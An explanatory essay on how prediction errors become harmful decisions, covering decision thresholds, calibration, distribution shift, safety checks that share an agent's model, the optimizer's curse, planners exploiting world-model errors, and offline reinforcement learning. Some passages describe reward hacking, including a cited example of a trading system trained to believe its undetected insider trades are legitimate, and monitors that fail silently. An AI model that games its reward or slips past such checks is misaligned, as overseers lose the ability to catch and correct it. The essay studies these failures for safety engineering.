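# Prediction errors that cause harmful decisions, and why they go unnoticed

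## How a prediction becomes an action

Many automated systems make a prediction and then act on it. A self-driving car estimates where a pedestrian will walk, then brakes or drives on. A hospital uses a model to estimate a patient's risk, then treats the patient or waits. Here, "prediction" means any estimate a system acts on, whether it concerns the future, the present state of the world or the effect of an action. A decision rule, such as "treat if predicted risk exceeds 20%", turns the prediction into an action. The rule balances the benefit of acting if the prediction is right against the harm of acting if it is wrong. When one is much larger than the other, a small error in the prediction can lead to a very bad action, and often nobody notices until the harm has happened.

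*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, imagines an agent (a system that takes actions in sequence towards a goal) in charge of a power grid. The agent estimates, confidently and wrongly, that a region is short of power and that an overload is unlikely, so it sends more power and overloads the grid. The paper gives this hypothetical case only one sentence, and in Texas, at least, people still decide whether to act on forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the state's grid operator, ERCOT, presents machine learning as a source of forecasts and real-time recommendations for human operators. Still, adding some numbers to the example shows how a modest error can become a disaster.

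### The grid with numbers

Suppose that sending power gains 10 if the region is short and loses 1,000 if it is not. Holding back gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the region is short, then

expected result of sending = 10p − 1,000(1 − p) = 1,010p − 1,000.

This is positive only when p exceeds 1,000/1,010, or about 0.990, so it is sensible to send power only above that threshold. The threshold depends only on the costs. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, when the probabilities are trustworthy, the best threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss.

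Now the model outputs 0.995. The rule computes an expected gain of 4.95, so the agent sends the power. But only 90% of situations that look like this one are real shortages, and at p = 0.90 the same formula gives an expected loss of 91. On average, ten such decisions bring nine gains of 10 and one loss of 1,000.

Regret measures how much worse the chosen action turned out than the best available action. In a single case it is 1,000 if the agent sends power to a region that did not need it, 10 if it holds back from a region that did, and 0 otherwise. When the true probability that a region needs power is 0.90, sending has an average regret of 100 and holding back has an average regret of 9. The decision rule worked correctly, but the faulty prediction led it to choose sending, which raised average regret by 91.

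The same error doesn't change the agent's decision when the true probability is 0.50. The model outputs 0.595, again 0.095 too high, but both numbers are far below 0.990, so the agent holds back either way.

| True probability | Prediction | Action taken | Best action | Expected loss due to the error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.995 | send | hold back | 91 | 0.009 |
| 0.50 | 0.595 | hold back | hold back | 0 | 0.009 |

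### Why an accuracy figure misses the difference

Engineers judge whether a model is good enough by comparing its predictions with labels. A label is the true outcome of a case, here 1 if the region was short and 0 if it was not. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between prediction and label. For cases with true probability q and prediction p, the score averages q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance, and no model can remove it. The second is the model's own error, which is 0.095², about 0.009, in both rows of the table.

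The raw squared-error scores are even less helpful. They are about 0.099 for the dangerous cases and 0.259 for the harmless ones, because a fifty-fifty outcome is harder to predict than a likely one. An engineer who used these scores to find the model's weak spots would start with the harmless cases.

An error changes the action only if the threshold falls between the true probability and the predicted one. Drawing on results from the 1960s, Flores and colleagues explain that squared error equals, up to a constant factor, regret averaged evenly over every threshold from 0 to 1. The range from 0.90 to 0.995 is as long as the range from 0.50 to 0.595, so an error spanning either range has the same squared error. But the grid has one threshold, which lies in only one of those ranges.

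Log loss, another common score, gives extra weight to extreme thresholds and does separate the two errors. The dangerous one adds about 0.209 to the score and the harmless one about 0.018. But log loss would also add 0.209 for a prediction of 0.005 where the truth was 0.10, even though the agent holds back in either case. No score can identify the harmful errors without some information about how bad each wrong decision would be. Flores and colleagues therefore propose versions of both scores that average regret only over the range of thresholds that the model's users consider plausible.

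Accuracy, the share of yes-or-no calls that are correct, does worst of all because it treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. If the engineers take anything above 0.5 as "short", then 0.90 and 0.995 count as the same answer. If they score the agent's actual decisions instead, sending power counts as right nine times in ten and holding back only once in ten, so accuracy favours the action that loses 91. When Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, accuracy was the most common metric at two of them, appearing in over half the papers, while log loss appeared in fewer than 5%. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) had already raised the more general objection, in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, that models learn to minimise an abstract distance between prediction and truth that takes no account of human harm.

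### Where an overconfident 0.995 comes from

A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the cases it gives 70% happen. In the example, only 180 of every 200 regions that the grid model marks 0.995 turn out short. If the model were well calibrated near the top of its scale, 199 would, and the threshold rule would make money.

A model can pass a calibration test overall and still fail badly on one kind of case. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train whose obstacle detector is right 99.99% of the time on average but fails consistently on people in wheelchairs. The detector's errors cluster on particular inputs, whereas steel axles break more or less at random. A second copy of the model would fail on the same inputs.

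A model can also lose its calibration after testing through distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it receives in use. Suppose that for years a certain pattern of meter readings meant a shortage in 199 cases out of 200. Then the region installs new equipment that sometimes produces the same pattern without a shortage, and the pattern now means a shortage in only 180 cases out of 200. The model still outputs 0.995 because the readings look the same. Amodei and colleagues reported this kind of overconfidence from their own work on speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings did very poorly on noisy ones and often assigned high confidence to wrong transcriptions.

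One standard remedy at the time was to reweight the training examples to resemble the new inputs. This method assumes that the mix of inputs has changed but the meaning of each input has not. That assumption fails on the imaginary grid. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that nobody can test this assumption without labels from the new setting, and that relying on it could lead to silent failures.

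A model can also leave out parts of the world entirely. In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) distinguishes these omissions from errors in the model, and lists control of the power grid among the high-stakes uses of AI then emerging. He gives an old example from the field, a car that won't start because there is a potato in the tail pipe. Builders don't include that condition in their models, and they couldn't list every other condition like it. Even unbiased estimates can mislead when a system picks the option with the highest estimate, a bias known as the optimizer's curse.

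### Why confidence makes an error worse

Suppose the grid agent can also ask a human operator to check the region before it decides whether to send power. The operator is always right, but asking lowers the payoff by 6. The agent then sends power only when the shortage is real, so the average payoff of asking is 10p − 6. This is better than holding back when p is above 0.6, and better than sending power without asking when p is below 0.994.

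With an accurate prediction of 0.90, the agent asks and gains 3. With the overconfident prediction of 0.995, it doesn't ask, even though the person is available, and it loses 91. Amodei and colleagues raised the same worry about medicine, where a classifier might give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that no one inspects the case. The error that turns 0.50 into 0.595 is still harmless, since both values are below 0.6.

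Engineers call the handover to a person a reject option. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a weakness in it. A classifier usually reports low confidence near the boundary between its two answers. This is reasonable where it has seen many examples of both. Where it has seen few or none, the boundary's position is largely an accident of the model's design, and distance from it is a poor guide to the chance of being right. So the cases that reach a person are mostly ambiguous ones among familiar inputs. For rare combinations of inputs, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend a manual check whatever the reported confidence. They add that this works only where there is time for a check, and that a system acting within milliseconds needs something closer to a dead man's switch.

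The same arithmetic applies to scoring language models on tests. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposed telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. The grid loses 100 for every 1 it can gain, and a penalty of 100 corresponds to t = 100/101, the same 0.990 threshold. Most tests set the penalty at zero, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for admitting doubt. A guess then never scores worse than "I don't know", so developers who select models by these scores favour models that guess when they are unsure.

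Another defence is a safety check that must approve each action, but a confident error can affect both the agent's decision and the check. Suppose a check catches 95 of every 100 false shortages and never blocks a real one. The expected result of the agent's policy at p = 0.90 rises from −91 to +4. If the check instead uses the same model as the agent, it gets the same 0.995 and approves every transfer, so the result stays at −91. Amodei and colleagues warned in 2016 that checks built on trained models may "fail silently and unpredictably" on unfamiliar data.

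Adding a second model from a different supplier helps, but later work suggests it is a weaker safeguard than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they tended to give the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same developer or were more accurate. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared decision models and language models at grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of the decision models' confident errors, though the data were not enough to determine whether the cause was shared training, over-literal reading or disagreement among the human raters. Asking one model the same question several times and looking for disagreement also misses errors that the model makes consistently, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes.

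A check with its own source of information helps. The driverless train in *Planning for Mistakes* has a safety controller that brakes when a gyroscope shows the train leaning too far in a curve, regardless of the speed model's reasoning. The equivalent on the grid would be a hard limit on each line's load, enforced by a meter on the line. Such a limit works whether or not the region is short of power.

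### What the agent can observe and what its designers can observe

When the agent decides, it has the meter readings, the predicted probability of 0.995 and a computed gain of 4.95. All of these would be the same if 0.995 were correct. The agent has no access to the true probability of 0.90. Nobody can observe that probability in a single case, because the region is either short or not, and it can be seen only as a frequency over many cases.

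Before the designers switch the system on, they can use a large stock of labelled records to check how many of the regions marked 0.995 were really short of power. But those records come from the old conditions, and once the system is running, as Amodei and colleagues observe, there are few labels or none. An unneeded transfer on a real grid may not trip anything, so an evening without trouble does not show whether the power was needed. Some methods estimate a model's error rate without labels, but they have to assume something about how the errors behave.

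Even with complete labels, early results can reassure the designers. If nine transfers in ten go well, there is about a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that the first six all do. The designers would then see a profit of 60 from a policy that loses an average of 91 per decision.

This is a silent failure, meaning one that produces no error message, alarm or visible drop in the measures being watched. No software crashed, the readings stayed within their normal range, and the test score on file did not change, so the overload was the first signal anyone received.

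Working out the cause of a harmful decision afterwards requires a record of the system's inputs. Utilities now use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read ...". This is one person's judgement, unsupported by a count. If it is even roughly right, many operators would struggle to tell afterwards whether the cause was a bad prediction or a bad rule.

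### A wrong prediction or a wrong goal

An overload can also happen when the system's predictions are accurate. Suppose the model correctly outputs 0.90, but someone has entered the loss from an unneeded transfer as 10 instead of 1,000. This error lowers the threshold to 0.5. The agent computes an expected gain of 8 and sends the power. The grid loses 91 on average, as before, and the two accidents look identical from the control room.

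Amodei and colleagues distinguish a wrong prediction from a wrong objective by asking what would happen if the system had perfect beliefs. The harm would disappear if the objective was correct and only the prediction was wrong, but a wrong objective would still cause harm, even with unlimited data. Better data would therefore lower the prediction from 0.995 to 0.90 and prevent the first accident, but it would not help with the second.

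*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, draws a similar distinction between mistakes, where the system did not know that its output would cause harm, and misalignment, where it did. In the paper's version of the power grid example, an agent overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. This is clearly a mistake, because the missing fact lies outside the system. The same is true of the paper's other example, in which an assistant tells a joke about death to a user at a funeral without having been told where the user is.

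The original version is less clear-cut. Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly enough to include the training process, and they list faulty training data as a possible source of misalignment. An overconfident estimate of 0.995 learned from unrepresentative records could arguably go under either heading.

They also leave mistakes out of the rest of their paper, arguing that ordinary safety engineering handles them well and that mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. The argument is reasonable for harm to humanity as a whole, which is the scale they have in mind, but it is no reason to expect blackouts, road deaths or deleted databases to be rare.

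Cases in which a bad incentive produces the false belief are the hardest to classify. Shah and colleagues describe a stock-trading system whose training rewards profit and penalises insider trading only when someone catches it. Training might then favour a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it has lost track of the fraudulent step. Judged by its beliefs alone, the system has made a wrong prediction about its own conduct. Shah and colleagues still count it as misalignment, because the reward selected for the error. Similarly, if training penalises a grid agent for blackouts in the region but not for overloads, an agent that overestimates shortages will score better than one that estimates them correctly. Engineers could correct the estimate with fresh data, but further training under the same reward would push it back up.

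## Planners that choose the action with the best predicted result

The grid agent used one probability to choose between two actions. Many systems instead estimate the results of dozens or thousands of possible actions and take the one with the highest estimate. Every estimate contains some error, so an action can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high. Choosing the top-ranked action therefore favors overestimates, and the estimate for the chosen action is too high on average. This effect is called the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it can be large.

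### Three options worth nothing

Suppose three options are all worth 0, and an analyst estimates the value of each with independent, normally distributed errors that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the analyst recommends the option with the highest estimate, which overstates that option's value by 0.85 on average.

To derive the number, write φ(v) for the density of one estimate and Φ(v) for the probability that it falls below v. The highest estimate is below v only if all three are, which has probability Φ(v)³, so its density is 3Φ(v)²φ(v). Its mean is

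∫ v · 3Φ(v)²φ(v) dv = 6 ∫ Φ(v)φ(v)² dv = 3 ∫ φ(v)² dv = 3/(2√π) ≈ 0.85.

The first step is integration by parts, using vφ(v) = −φ′(v). In the second, Φ can be replaced by ½ because φ² is symmetric about 0 and Φ(v) and Φ(−v) average ½.

The bias does not depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that fits on one line. Let V stand for estimates and μ for true values, let k be the option the analyst chooses, and let m be the one that is really best. Then

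V_k − μ_k ≥ V_k − μ_m ≥ V_m − μ_m.

The left-hand step holds because no option is worth more than m, and the right-hand step holds because no estimate is higher than V_k. The estimate of m is unbiased, so the last expression averages 0, and the overestimate of the chosen option therefore averages at least 0. It averages exactly 0 only if the analyst never picks a wrong option.

The overestimate keeps growing as the list of options gets longer, but slowly. When all options have the same true value, it averages 0.56 standard deviations of the prediction error for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For L nearly tied options whose errors have standard deviation σ, it grows roughly like σ√(2 log L), where log is the natural logarithm. This formula is too high for short lists, giving 2.15 standard deviations for ten options.

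Larger differences between the options reduce the overestimate, though less than Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated a choice among three options with values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, but the simulation contained an error, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed. In the corrected results, when Δ is one standard deviation, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the average overestimate is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 originally reported. When Δ is three standard deviations, the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

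Errors that all the options share don't change how they rank. Suppose an analyst is comparing two equally good plans for developing an oil field, and is equally likely to overrate or underrate each by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the analyst picks an overrated plan 75% of the time, because that is how often at least one plan is overrated. If both errors come from one estimate of how much oil is in the ground, both plans are overrated half the time and underrated the other half, so the average overestimate is zero.

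The option with the highest estimate can be the right choice even if its value is overestimated, as the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). The harm comes when the inflated estimate is also used to decide something else, such as whether to act at all. Suppose doing nothing is worth a certain 0.5, and the analyst acts only if the best estimate is higher. With one worthless option on the list, the analyst wrongly acts 31% of the time. This rises to 67% with three and 97.5% with ten, even though the individual estimates are no less accurate. Each mistake has a regret of 0.5.

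The shortfall appears only as an average over many decisions, so the analyst can't detect it from a single one. Detecting it also requires having kept the original estimates to compare with the results.

### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy reading and combine it with what is already known about options of that kind. If their true values average m with standard deviation τ, the estimate V has an error with standard deviation σ, and both follow a bell curve, the corrected estimate is

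m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (V − m).

The noisier the estimate, the closer the correction pulls it to m. The three worthless options all have the same true value, so τ is 0, every corrected estimate is 0 and the disappointment disappears.

The correction can also change which option looks best. A reader's comment on the blog post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others each hold 45 coins, but their labels have random errors with a standard deviation of about 8, and the highest label is 60. Someone who knew that such boxes usually hold 45 coins, give or take 5, would correct the 60 to about 49 and take the box labeled 50.

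The method works because the corrected estimate is the average true value given everything the analyst has seen. The choice depends on the same information, so choosing adds no bias. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that sets out the proof, adds that the corrected choices are on average at least as good as the uncorrected ones. But both results require the right values of m and τ, and Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get them. An analyst who wrongly assumes that the three worthless options vary with τ = 1 will halve the estimates but still expect the chosen option to be worth 0.42.

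Another remedy needs no prior knowledge. The analyst makes two independent estimates of every option, chooses with one set and forecasts the result with the other. The second set played no part in the selection, so its forecast has no selection bias. Engineers keep test data apart from the data they use to choose between models for the same reason. However, the choice and the forecast each use only part of the evidence, and the method corrects only the forecast, since the choice still depends on a single noisy set of estimates.

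### When the sellers do the choosing

In a market, the other party can determine which prediction errors a company acts on. Zillow, an American property website, ran a business that used price models to help it buy homes directly from their owners and resell them. Suppose such a company offers exactly what it estimates each home is worth, and owners know the true value and accept only offers above it. Even if the estimates are right on average over all homes, the company overpays for the homes it buys. If its errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, it overpays by an average of 0.80σ, the mean of the upper half of the curve, which is about $12,000 a home when σ is $15,000.

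Bidding lower doesn't help if owners accept only when they gain, because the company then buys fewer homes and still loses money on each one. The company needs owners who will accept less money for a quick sale. If a quick sale is worth c to them and the company lowers every offer by c, it earns c − 0.80σ per home before costs. Gelman notes that this problem, the winner's curse, is mathematically similar to the optimizer's curse.

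Zillow announced in November 2021 that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down its stock of homes by about $304 million for the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Management blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices. The write-down doesn't show how much of the loss arose because owners were more likely to accept offers that were too high. Misforecasting a volatile market would have hurt the company even if owners had accepted its offers at random.

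### Planning inside a world model

A world model is a learned model that predicts the results of possible actions. A robot's planner can use one to test hundreds of action sequences before the robot moves, and then carry out the sequence with the best predicted result. Model exploitation means choosing a plan that looks good only because the world model is wrong about it.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, using simulated tasks such as PushT, where a robot pushes a block to a target, and Cube, where it moves a cube. Their world models turn a camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict the latent state 25 steps after a plan begins. The planner picks the plan whose predicted latent state has the smallest squared distance to the latent state of a goal image. Here, a flattering error is one that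 makes this distance too small.

Success rates are a poor way to compare such models. Changing the model also changes which plans the planner searches and where the robot goes, so a higher success rate may not reflect better choices. Lu and colleagues therefore froze the planner's final list in each situation, drew 128 candidates from it and ran every one in the simulator. They then had each model choose from the same candidates. Because they knew how every candidate would turn out, they could measure regret directly. This is rarely possible outside a simulator, where a robot carries out only one plan and the results of the others remain unknown.

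They took six released combinations of model and task and trained each one further with three recipes, giving 18 configurations. On the development pools, the candidate lists they used while designing their method, prediction error fell in all 18, by up to 23%. The planner's choices improved significantly in only 7, so an engineer who tracked only prediction error would not have known that the other 11 showed no significant improvement. On Cube, one recipe cut the error by 23% and changed 80% of the choices, but 13% of the choices got better, 16% got worse and the rest were ties.

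### Errors that change the ranking

The explanation is the one from the oil field. A planner only compares candidates, so adding the same amount to every predicted cost, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves its choice unchanged. Lu and colleagues strip out this harmless part of the error and call the remainder the decision-relevant residual, or DRR. Let c_k be the true cost of candidate k and ĉ_k its predicted cost. Find the multiplier a > 0 and the shift b that bring the predictions as close as possible to the truth. The DRR is the largest error that still remains:

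DRR = the lowest achievable value of max_k |aĉ_k + b − c_k|.

An invented example with three plans shows how different this is from ordinary prediction error.

| | True cost | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Plan 2 | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| Plan 3 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| Mean squared error | | 100 | 0.67 |
| DRR | | 0 | 0.875 |
| Plan chosen | | 1 | 2 |
| Regret | | 0 | 1 |

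Model A is wrong by 10 every time and chooses correctly. Model B is far more accurate and chooses the wrong plan.

The planner's regret, the amount by which the true cost of the chosen plan exceeds that of the best plan, is at most 2 × DRR. This is because, after the best rescaling, each prediction is within one DRR of the truth, so the chosen plan can look better than it is by at most one DRR and the best plan can look worse than it is by at most one DRR. In the table, the limit is 1.75 and the regret is 1. If the best plan beats the runner-up by more than 2 × DRR, the planner is certain to choose it.

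This guarantee covers cost in the latent space. The theorem doesn't establish whether a lower latent cost puts the block nearer the target, so Lu and colleagues tested this. They compared how much training had reduced an averaged version of the DRR on the development pools with how much choices improved on fresh test pools. Across the 18 configurations, the rank correlation between the two was 0.82, compared with 0.61 when the reduction in squared prediction error was used instead. For example, a recipe for PushT and a recipe for Cube both cut squared error by 23%, but the PushT recipe cut the DRR by 19% and closed 57% of the gap to perfect-foresight choices, while the Cube recipe cut the DRR by 3% and closed 8% of the gap.

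The sample is small, with eighteen configurations that share six starting models, and the DRR correlation was not one of the nine preregistered hypotheses. The preregistered measure, how often a model puts two candidates in the right order, reached 0.73. Both measures do better than prediction error, but calculating them requires the true outcomes of plans the robot would normally never carry out.

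The margin condition fails when the best candidates are nearly tied, and a planner's search concentrates on such candidates. With L near-ties, the planner picks the candidate with the largest overestimate, which grows like σ√(2 log L), as in Smith and Winkler's problem. Consistent with this, longer frozen lists kept improving the choices when the researchers scored plans by their true futures, but the benefit soon levelled off when they scored plans with the world model.

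### Averaging several models

If some errors arise by chance in a particular training run, averaging several runs should partly cancel them. Lu and colleagues trained three copies, or checkpoints, of each model from different random seeds. They put each checkpoint's costs on a common scale, averaged them and added a penalty where the checkpoints disagreed. If the errors were fully independent, averaging M checkpoints would shrink them by a factor of √M.

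On PushT with one family of models, the robot succeeded in 89.6% of test scenes with a single checkpoint and 92.0% with three. The 95% interval for the gain is 0.4 to 4.5 percentage points. Searching more plans doesn't remove the model's errors, and when the single checkpoint considered three times as many plans, using the same amount of computing as three checkpoints, the success rate was 89.3%.

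The three-checkpoint rule gave one of the better results, but its average gain in success was only half a point over nine preregistered comparisons, six of which were positive. On the frozen lists, it chose better than a single checkpoint in 12 of 18 configurations. Checkpoints that differ only in their random seed share most of their errors, as language models from one developer tend to. Lu and colleagues estimated that at most 28% of the relevant error was independent, and almost none on some tasks. Mixing checkpoints from different training recipes raised the independent share and seemed to help more, although the improvement was not statistically clear for any single task. The method also triples the computation, and on one task a planning call took 74 seconds instead of 24, which would rule it out for a moving car.

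### What a harder search finds

The planners in that study sample plans and keep the best. Others start from a plan and adjust it step by step in whatever direction improves the predicted result, which gives them many more chances to reach plans that the model misjudges. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tracked such a search at 720 points in a simulated maze. The executed error, which is the latent distance between where a plan actually ended and its subgoal, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 adjustments, then was 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling throughout, and the gap between the two, called optimism, grew from 8.6 to 16.7. After the first few adjustments, almost all of the predicted improvement came from error in the model.

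Liu and colleagues then used the same frozen model to rank plans from three sources, eight at a time, at 300 saved points. They ran every plan from the same starting state to see which was best. Picking at random would find the best of eight 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the eight plans | Correlation of predicted and real ranking | Model picks the best plan | Real error of the plan picked | Average optimism |
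|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long step-by-step searches | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| A network trained to propose plans for the goal | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

The model could rank ordinary plans moderately well, but it did no better than chance on plans that a search had already adjusted to improve their predicted results. A validation score from recorded data is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will rank the plans a planner produces. Recorded plans were the easiest to rank but still gave the worst results, because few of them led towards the goal. It worked best to have the proposal network supply plans and the world model choose among them. With 100 proposals and no adjustment, the real error was 20.2, lower than the long search reached at any stage.

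A plan that exploits the model's errors can look odd in ways that its predicted cost doesn't reflect. In *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, Pham and Bera (2026) show one search on PushT that lowered the predicted cost to 4.40, below the 4.75 of an expert's plan, while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. Their own planner also decodes the predicted latent state into a description of the final position, which must match the goal. It starts from learned proposals and clips extreme actions. Success over four tasks rose from 77.5% to 94.8%, but this compares whole systems, so the gain can't be credited to the decoder alone. The decoder and the original cost use the same predicted future, so an error in that prediction can still pass both tests.

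### Could any imperfect model be safe to plan with?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a model could be wrong about the world and still never rank a worse course of action above a better one. The paper compares policies, rules that specify what to do in each situation. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average in the real world and J′(π) for what it earns in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

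J(π) > J(π′) and J′(π′) > J′(π).

In other words, the policy that the model predicts will do better actually does worse. This definition doesn't depend on the size of the model's errors, so a model with large errors is safe if it always ranks policies correctly, as Model A does in the table of three plans.

The main theorem is that such safety is almost unattainable when the set of policies contains at least one policy and all the slightly different versions of it. On any such set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks every pair of policies correctly or gives all policies the same value. So if a model treats some real differences as ties, it must also rank some pair backwards, unless it treats all the policies as tied.

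At any policy, one direction of small changes raises real reward fastest, and one raises predicted reward fastest. Unless the model ranks all policies exactly as real reward does, these directions differ at some policy, and some small change there raises predicted reward while lowering real reward. Restricting the planner to nearly optimal policies, or to policies that almost always take the same action in the same situation, doesn't help, because both sets still contain all the small variations. For a finite list of policies, a safe imperfect model may exist, but the researchers found a case where none exists and know of no simple test for whether one does.

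Reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a flawed objective and badly on the intended one, is the same kind of reversal, but between two reward functions instead of two models. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that any pair of policies that exploits a wrong model would also exploit some wrong reward in the real world. The converse is false because some rewards depend only on the action taken, so errors in predicting what happens next can't change how the policies rank.

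Since exact safety is out of reach, the researchers ask when a model can avoid large reversals. Call a reversal larger than ε if reality prefers one policy by more than ε while the model prefers the other by more than ε. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the model's worst one-step error, the largest amount of probability that it puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. No reversal larger than ε is possible if the planner's effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to it, is at most

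H = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

If ε = 1, the largest possible reward for a single step, a model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability has a safe horizon of 11 steps. To reach 101 steps, the error must fall to 0.01%. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), so planning ten times as far requires an error one hundredth as large. Designers can seldom use the formula directly, because δ is the worst error over every state and action, including those with no data.

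### How far the worst case reaches

The theorem guarantees that at least one pair of policies is wrongly ranked, but not that a planner will ever compare those two policies or that the difference between them will matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues doubt that small, rare reversals pose much danger in practice, and their proofs cover only worlds with a finite number of states and actions.

A driving study narrows the question to one decision. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, describe a planner for simulated cars that scores 135 possible manoeuvres every tenth of a second. They prove that the regret of taking the manoeuvre with the highest score is at most the model's error on that manoeuvre minus its error on the one that is really best. Suppose the best is worth 50 and the model gives it 52, while another is worth 40 and gets 55. The planner picks the second, with a regret of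 10, and the limit is 15 − 2 = 13. Errors on the other 133 are irrelevant as long as none of them wins. (The car actually follows a weighted average of its best-scoring manoeuvres, so the bound describes it only approximately.)

This requires much less than accuracy everywhere, but one of the two errors that matter is on the manoeuvre the search chose for its high score. Qu and colleagues also prove that if the model is unbiased for each fixed manoeuvre, it overestimates the chosen one by at least the average regret. They expect the worst overestimates where training data are missing. Logs of competent driving contain few crashes, so they had weaker drivers cause some in simulation and trained the model on the consequences.

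The developers also guard against the false prediction that braking raises the risk of a collision. A model may learn this from driving records because hard braking and danger occur together in them. A planner that minimises predicted risk would then avoid braking when it is most needed. To prevent this, the developers penalise the model in training whenever it predicts more risk for a manoeuvre with braking than for the same manoeuvre without it.

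If the second theorem's assumption held, a planner's average regret would be no more than the average shortfall between the return it predicted for its chosen plans and the return it received. This shortfall can be measured without trying the alternatives. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, measured it for several planners that steered a simulated robot past hazards. Some improved a plan step by step, and others sampled up to 128 times as many plans as usual. At a horizon of 10 steps, every planner overestimated its return by a similar amount, with averages between 2.05 and 2.19.

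So a different or heavier search did not noticeably increase exploitation here, unlike in the maze. Younger attributes the general optimism to the way the model learns long-term value, which deliberately favours the better outcomes in the data. This violates the assumption that the model is unbiased, so regret could be larger than the shortfall of 2. If the method adds the same amount to every plan's predicted value, it does not change which plan is chosen. But Younger could measure the shortfall only for plans the robot carried out, so it is unknown whether the rejected plans were overrated to the same degree. Optimism was higher at a horizon of 30 steps, between 2.41 and 2.56. This is consistent with errors building up as the model predicts further ahead, although each horizon had a separately trained model.

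The failures in Younger's experiment were also easier to detect than they would have been from the inflated returns alone. A separate network predicted the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planners checked each plan against a safety margin. Between 93% and 98% of each planner's violations came within 10 steps of a plan that had failed this check. The planners carried out the flagged plans anyway because they had no safer fallback.

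## Estimated values for actions that were never tried

A planner that carries out its plans can compare each result with the prediction, but in offline reinforcement learning, a system learns what to do from a fixed set of records and can't try anything while it learns. Hospitals, for example, hold years of records of treatments and outcomes, but nobody would let a half-trained system experiment on patients. The records cover only the actions that people took. To do better than those people, the learner must estimate what other actions would have led to, which the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes as answering "what if" questions. Extrapolation error is error in the estimated value of actions that the records hardly contain.

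### How one wrong estimate spreads backwards

The learner trains a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and following its policy afterwards. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount γ, here 0.99. A record consists of a situation s, an action a, the reward r and the next situation s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards an update target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

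target = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The maximum runs over every action available in s′, including those that appear in no record.

Suppose the records come from a warehouse robot that sometimes drives down a ramp. Every recorded descent is slow and worth 1. The records contain no fast descents, but the network still outputs a value of 5 for one. In reality, the robot would tip over and earn 0. The move that brings the robot to the ramp earns nothing by itself, so its target should be 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. But the target is calculated from the maximum value, which is now 5, so it becomes 0.99 × 5 = 4.95.

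On the next pass through the records, the move before that one gets a target of 0.99 × 4.95, or about 4.90, instead of 0.98. Each further pass can carry the error back one more move. The error shrinks by only 1% per move, so it takes 69 moves to halve.

This can change decisions far from the ramp. Suppose one turning at a junction leads to the ramp and the other to a level route. The learner values the first at 4.95 and the second, correctly, at 2, so the robot turns towards the ramp, even though the records contain both turnings. It then drives down fast and falls, for a regret of 2. If the builders fit a speed limiter before launch, the robot still takes the wrong turning but gets down safely, and earns 0.99 instead of 2.

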